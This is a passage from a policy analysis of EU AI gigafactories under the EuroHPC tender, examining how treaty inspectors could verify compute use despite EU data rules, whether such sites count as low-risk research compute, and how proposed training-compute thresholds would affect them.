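The tender makes such inspections difficult. EuroHPC JU requires the consortium to store and process operational data, logs, metadata and telemetry "exclusively within the territory of the EU", except for services anchor customers run themselves. The consortium must also keep data on the site's activities out of reach of courts and security agencies in "ineligible" countries, and may not subcontract data processing to companies based outside the EU. These rules protect European customers from foreign governments, but they also cover the records an inspector would need.

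China is the most difficult case because it would be an obvious party to a worldwide limit on frontier training but is not on the tender's list of eligible countries. The United States is on the list, although the EU is also worried about American laws that apply to data held abroad.

The rules may allow inspections, since EuroHPC JU mainly wants to prevent "unauthorised" access, and inspections under a treaty the EU had signed would arguably be authorised. But a consortium could be reluctant to open its logs on that basis, because it will have promised customers that their data is safe. The EU would probably have to write inspection rights into the contracts or into law. The cooperation agreements that the Council allows EuroHPC JU to make with other countries would not be enough by themselves, since they deal with who may join a consortium or use a site.

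There are several ways to reconcile inspections with the data rules.

EU inspectors could examine the records and report only their findings to other governments. This option fits the tender best, because no foreign official would see the logs. It also requires the most trust, because the EU would be checking sites in which it has a financial and political interest. In nuclear safeguards, EU inspectors work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a similar arrangement might make the findings more credible.

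Foreign inspectors could instead read the records at the gigafactory, without taking copies. The contract terms in EuroHPC JU's June slides require everyone to store, access and process data within the EU, and a supervised visit would meet that condition. It would not fully shield the data from other countries, because an inspector could remember, for example, that a particular company had rented 5,000 chips in March. The EU could reduce this risk by replacing customers' names with codes.

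A third possibility is for the operator to produce a summary. It might show that no customer had used more than 560,000 chip-hours, or list the five largest users by code instead of name, with how many chips each used and when. This would reveal very little about customers, but other governments would have to trust the operator's figures, so someone would still need to check them against the original logs from time to time.

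An independent power meter could provide part of that check. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspecting side installs and owns the meter, so the operator can't alter the readings. The readings would probably count as telemetry under the tender, but they would not have to leave the EU, because a computer at the site could analyse them and send foreign inspectors only the result, such as whether it detected a large training run that week.

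For routine checks, a summary backed by EU inspectors and a meter seems most practical. Visits by foreign inspectors would be more useful when the summary and the meter did not match, or when another government suspected an undeclared run.

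## Can a gigafactory count as low-risk public research compute?

A gigafactory as a whole cannot count as low-risk public research compute. Customers of the commercial share could rent enough chips for a very large training run, and even the computing time that public bodies buy could support a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Part of a gigafactory could qualify only if the operator set aside some chips that nobody could use for a large run.

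### Where the presumption comes from

The published case for exempting some computers from controls is based on their size rather than who owns them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that governments "exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute" from their controls, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly calls for definitions that exclude the vast majority of computing, which has nothing to do with industrial-scale AI.

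Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, turned this idea into a procedure. Inspectors would first locate AI chips, then exclude sites that could not carry out a large training run and check only the rest. This would spare people who are very unlikely to contribute to the risk, such as someone with a personal computer, from inspection.

Elsewhere in the same work, Scher and Thiergart suggest making chips easier to track by encouraging universities that own small numbers of them to move them into large data centres. Alternatively, governments could give universities cheap access to a shared national machine so that they don't need their own chips. Moving academic work to a large public site was therefore meant to bring that work under supervision, not to exempt the site from it.

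*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also limits its scope by size. It covers only computing that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, because checking anything smaller could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware.

A typical university machine is low-risk under this reasoning because it is small, so a much larger machine doesn't become low-risk when public bodies pay for part of it. This is an inference, since none of these works discusses gigafactories, but it is hard to see how their argument could support the opposite conclusion.

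### How low the limits could be

Whether a site is "small" depends on the limit in the agreement, and the proposed limits differ enormously. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems that exceed an agreed amount of computing.

In the same autumn, President Biden issued an executive order that only required companies to report. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that cloud providers had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision, so a large gigafactory could have opened well below the reporting threshold.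 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, has proposed much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It has three limits on training:

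- A run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training run is prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception.

The draft also requires countries to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes 16 as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, so the limit would exempt that lab but almost nothing larger. Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of what they would cover.

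The limit is set in H100-equivalents based on 16-bit speed alone, so newer chips count for less than they do under the EU tender. Even on that measure, a Lot 2 site that opened with 8,800 GB300 chips would be at about 1,400 times the limit, and a single rack of 72 would be at 11 times the limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several treaty proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's proposal and a later one by Miotti and colleagues would regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷. The table shows how long a Lot 2 site of the minimum opening size would take to reach each limit if one customer used all 8,800 GB300s for 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

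| Training compute | What happens above it | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 19 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues); reporting of biological models (US order) | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training (Scher and colleagues) | 32 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification (EU AI Act); regulation or a limit in three other proposals | 13 days |
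| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting (US order) | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban on training (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues) | 3.6 years |

Only at 10²⁷ FLOP could an inspector reasonably ignore a new gigafactory because of its size, and even then only until it expanded.

### Five tests for low-risk research compute

Size is the published reason for the presumption, but people who trust a research machine probably also expect to know who is using it, for what, and with what result. They probably also assume that its users aren't racing a competitor. The five tests below are an attempt to spell out these expectations, not a published standard.

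| Test | Academic allocation | Public share | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for frontier training | Yes | Too small for the 2026 frontier, but not for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | No, if one customer rents much of a large site |
| Users known and reviewed | Yes | Known; the EU has not decided how to review them | Screened, but not reviewed |
| Purpose declared | Yes, in the proposal | Likely for free Union access time; each state decides for its own hours | Not required |
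| Results reported | Yes, after the project | Undecided | Not required |
| No strong commercial motive | Usually | Mixed, because start-ups can use it and states can resell it | No |

An academic allocation does well on every test, but it is low-risk mainly because it is small. The weather-forecasting group has enough hours for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the group lied about its purpose and never filed a report, it would need more than 40 times as many hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

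But an allocation of that size carries risks in some fields. The American order set its limit for biological models at 10²³ FLOP because of safety and security concerns, and a biology group with the same number of hours could exceed it. One model had already exceeded the limit by July 2024, according to an estimate cited in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

The public share is harder to classify because its users differ so much. A ministry running a translation tool would raise no concern. EUROPA, the consortium that won the EU's competition for a frontier model, would also easily pass some of the tests, because a jury selected it and its members and plans are public. But it plans to train a frontier model, which requires a large run even when the user and purpose are known.

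A company in the commercial share could pass the consortium's screening and still fail all five tests without breaking any published rule.

Commercial motive is the weakest of the tests. It is some evidence that a developer will train a very large model, because a company with a product to sell has more reason than most universities to train the largest model it can afford. But a government might pay for an equally large model for prestige or security. Scher and colleagues' draft limits apply whether or not anyone expects to make money.

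### One year of the public share as a single training run

The size test is decisive for the public share, so it is worth working through. Take the earlier example of a Lot 2 site that opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents, where €400 million buys the public about 27.6 million hours a year at €2.90 each. If the EU and the states gave a whole year's hours to one project, and the operator cleared the site for it, the project would occupy every chip for about a month:

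27.6 million hours ÷ 40,000 = 690 hours ≈ 29 days

If the chips were real H100s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit training, the total would be:

(27.6 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is four times the EU's threshold for notification and 40 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

The total depends on the price, how many of the hours suit training, and which chips the consortium installs. The next table shows the total under different assumptions about these.

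| Hours given to one project | Time on the whole site | With H100s | With GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public hours at €2.90 | 29 days | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Only hours suited to training, at €2.90 | 17 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The EU's half of those training hours, at €2.90 | 9 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Only hours suited to training, at €1 | 50 days | 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

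Most of these results are above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by much. If utilisation were 30% instead of 40%, the GB300 figure in the second row would fall just below 10²⁵. If the site's equipment were so cheap that the EU's 17% limit reduced the public purchase to €180 million, the training hours at €2.90 would provide only about 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. Training in 8-bit numbers would double all the figures.

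The project doesn't need the whole site, which an operator might not clear for a public customer because the contract asks for large blocks only where possible. The same 27.6 million hours would keep about 690 GB300s, or ten racks, running all year and provide the same 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator could house them in a small part of the building. Developers usually want to spend less than a year on one run, so a project would more likely ask for 20 racks for six months.

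The public share also counts as large under Baker and colleagues' definition, because its yearly hours could run 2,000 GB300s for about four months.

The public share is still not a frontier data centre, since even 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is less than a tenth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. An agreement might reasonably treat the public share as low-risk if its compute limit rose with the frontier, but not if the limit were fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP or less.

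### Three ways to classify a gigafactory

An agreement could classify a gigafactory by its total capacity, classify each customer's block of computing time separately, or exempt a part of the site that physically cannot do large runs.

#### Classify the whole site by its capacity

The simplest rule is to supervise the whole gigafactory because it has enough chips to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for the general principle that any capacity large enough for a violation must be under some form of control. Applying this principle to gigafactories is a small inference. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a site that can pass it in 13 days has to be covered.

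Inspectors would not have to trust anyone's account of who is using the chips. This is useful at a gigafactory because the public share is a number of hours rather than a particular set of machines, so the same chip could run jobs for a university on Monday and an American cloud company on Tuesday.

A site's official label can also change. Under Article 12b(6) of the EuroHPC Regulation, the Council of the EU allows an existing AI Factory to "substantially scale up" and become a gigafactory. If an agreement exempted AI Factories by name, an exempt research machine could grow into a frontier data centre.

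One could object that this capacity-based rule covers too much. Applied consistently, it would include JUPITER, Europe's leading research supercomputer, because one user with the whole machine could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days.

The treaty should probably cover public computing sites, but it need not apply the same checks to all of them. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body vary the checks according to how likely a site is to be used for AI. There would be a good case for lighter checks at JUPITER, because it splits its time among many projects and most allocations are far too small to matter. The case would be much weaker for a gigafactory, since the Council lists developing foundation models among the programme's purposes.

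Inspectors can use billing records to rule out any customer who has used too few chip-hours to reach the limit. This would clear nearly all academic projects without any questions about their research.

#### Classify each allocation by size and purpose

A rule could instead classify risk by the work being done. The weather model would be low-risk wherever the group trained it, but a chatbot that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would not be, even if a start-up trained it entirely on free public computing time. This is appealing because the danger comes from particular models rather than from the facilities where they are trained.

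Scher and colleagues partly take this approach inside their monitored facilities. Their treaty body could make exceptions for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also leave research on specific applications, such as climate modelling and drug discovery, unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI capabilities. (A large training run for such research would still need approval.)

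But this rule depends heavily on what users declare. A developer could split one run among the EU's hours, a state's hours and a commercial cloud, so that each part looked small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that current rules provide no independent technical way to check whether developers have reported their computing accurately or disclosed every relevant run. Physical measurements also would not reveal whether a developer had declared a false purpose.

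Inspectors could reduce the problem by adding up all the computing behind each model, as the AI Act already requires developers to do. They could also check larger projects more closely, and relax the checks for a harmless purpose only after seeing evidence of that purpose. The MIRI draft would require anyone seeking approval for a run above 10²² FLOP to show inspectors the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computing.

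EuroHPC JU could ask for something like this in return for free computing time. It would be much harder to get from a paying customer, and harder still from the customers of an American cloud company that runs its own block of chips. Classifying allocations could therefore work well for the public share, but would give inspectors the least information about the commercial share, which concerns them most.

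#### Separate a research partition with a hard cap

The operator could reserve some racks for research and make them physically unfit for large training runs. Inspectors could then spend little time on those racks and concentrate on the rest of the site.

The operator could easily add a cap in the scheduling software, but could just as easily remove it. Scher and Thiergart describe a sturdier method, in which the operator groups chips into small pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The chips in a pod can still answer users' questions, but they can't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing anyone's code.

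Scher and Thiergart propose this mainly to separate inference from training. Using it to protect research extends their idea, but the numbers look favourable. A single rack of 72 GB300s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, so it would need more than four years to reach 10²⁵. One rack is still enough for most science, and could train OpenEuroLLM's nine-billion-parameter model in about three months.

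The partition could be small. At €2.90 an hour, the public hours suited to training are equivalent to about 415 GB300s running all year, or six of the site's 122 racks. The consortium could not include those racks in a large block for a commercial customer, but it could still sell their spare time for inference or fine-tuning.

A more serious objection is that several racks might work together despite the slow connections. Scher and Thiergart think progress in training across distant sites could undermine any exemption for small clusters, since 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each might together replace one with 100,000.

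The best protection is to limit the size of the whole partition as well as each pod. Four GB300 racks could do about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, so even a project that combined all four would stay below the EU's threshold. For 8-bit training, the limit would be two racks. A partition that small could no longer hold all the public training hours, so some research would have to run in the supervised part of the site.

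Some public projects would not fit in any such partition. The winner of a competition for open frontier models would need far more than one rack, and so might a government that wanted a national model. They could still use the gigafactory, but under the same supervision as a company. This is sensible, because these are the public projects an inspector would most want to know about.

The tender does not require a research partition. EuroHPC's governing board could put a size cap in its conditions for Union access time, and each state could do the same for its own hours. Article 12b(17) would help enforce a cap measured in hours, because the agreement with each site must set out how the operator accounts for the time EU users receive. The separate network is a bigger request, and EuroHPC JU would probably have to negotiate it with each winning consortium.

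The strongest arrangement would combine two of these approaches. An agreement would cover the whole site because of its capacity and exempt only a partition that inspectors had checked. Inspectors could use the classification of individual allocations to decide where to look in the rest of the site, but calling a large run research would not exempt it from supervision.

### Would strict treatment burden ordinary science?

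Researchers could reasonably worry that rules for frontier companies would slow their own work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives some support for this worry. It compares the computing power needed for harmful uses of small AI models with that needed for ordinary projects, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing phone calls. It concludes that a limit low enough to block the harmful uses would also disrupt many legitimate ones.

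The strength of this objection depends almost entirely on the limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would affect hardly any academic projects, since it is about 20 times what the largest AI for Science allocation provides.

A ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would also leave the weather group and OpenEuroLLM's nine-billion-parameter model unaffected, but it would stop a company from using a full Large Scale allocation for one model.

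The approval requirement starts at 10²² FLOP, which takes an H100 at 40% utilisation about 7,000 hours. Even the smallest AI for Science allocation provides 80,000 chip-hours on a machine with four chips per node, so almost every group that used its allocation to train a single model would need approval before starting. Under the MIRI draft, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to give that approval in person at the site. The treaty body could presume approval for fields it considered safe, which would help, but someone would still have to process hundreds of applications.

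EuroHPC JU could reduce some of the extra work by giving an inspector the relevant figures from a group's existing application. The change would affect a commercial customer in a gigafactory much more, because it would otherwise have to disclose very little.

But a cap that spares science now might not do so for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2029, less than the largest AI for Science allocation. The parties to an agreement would then have to lower the cap and inspect many more research projects, or accept that ordinary allocations could produce models they had once treated as dangerous. To avoid this choice, Scher and colleagues propose also restricting research that makes AI training more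 efficient. That might keep the cap stable, but it would burden computer scientists much more than any rule about gigafactories would.
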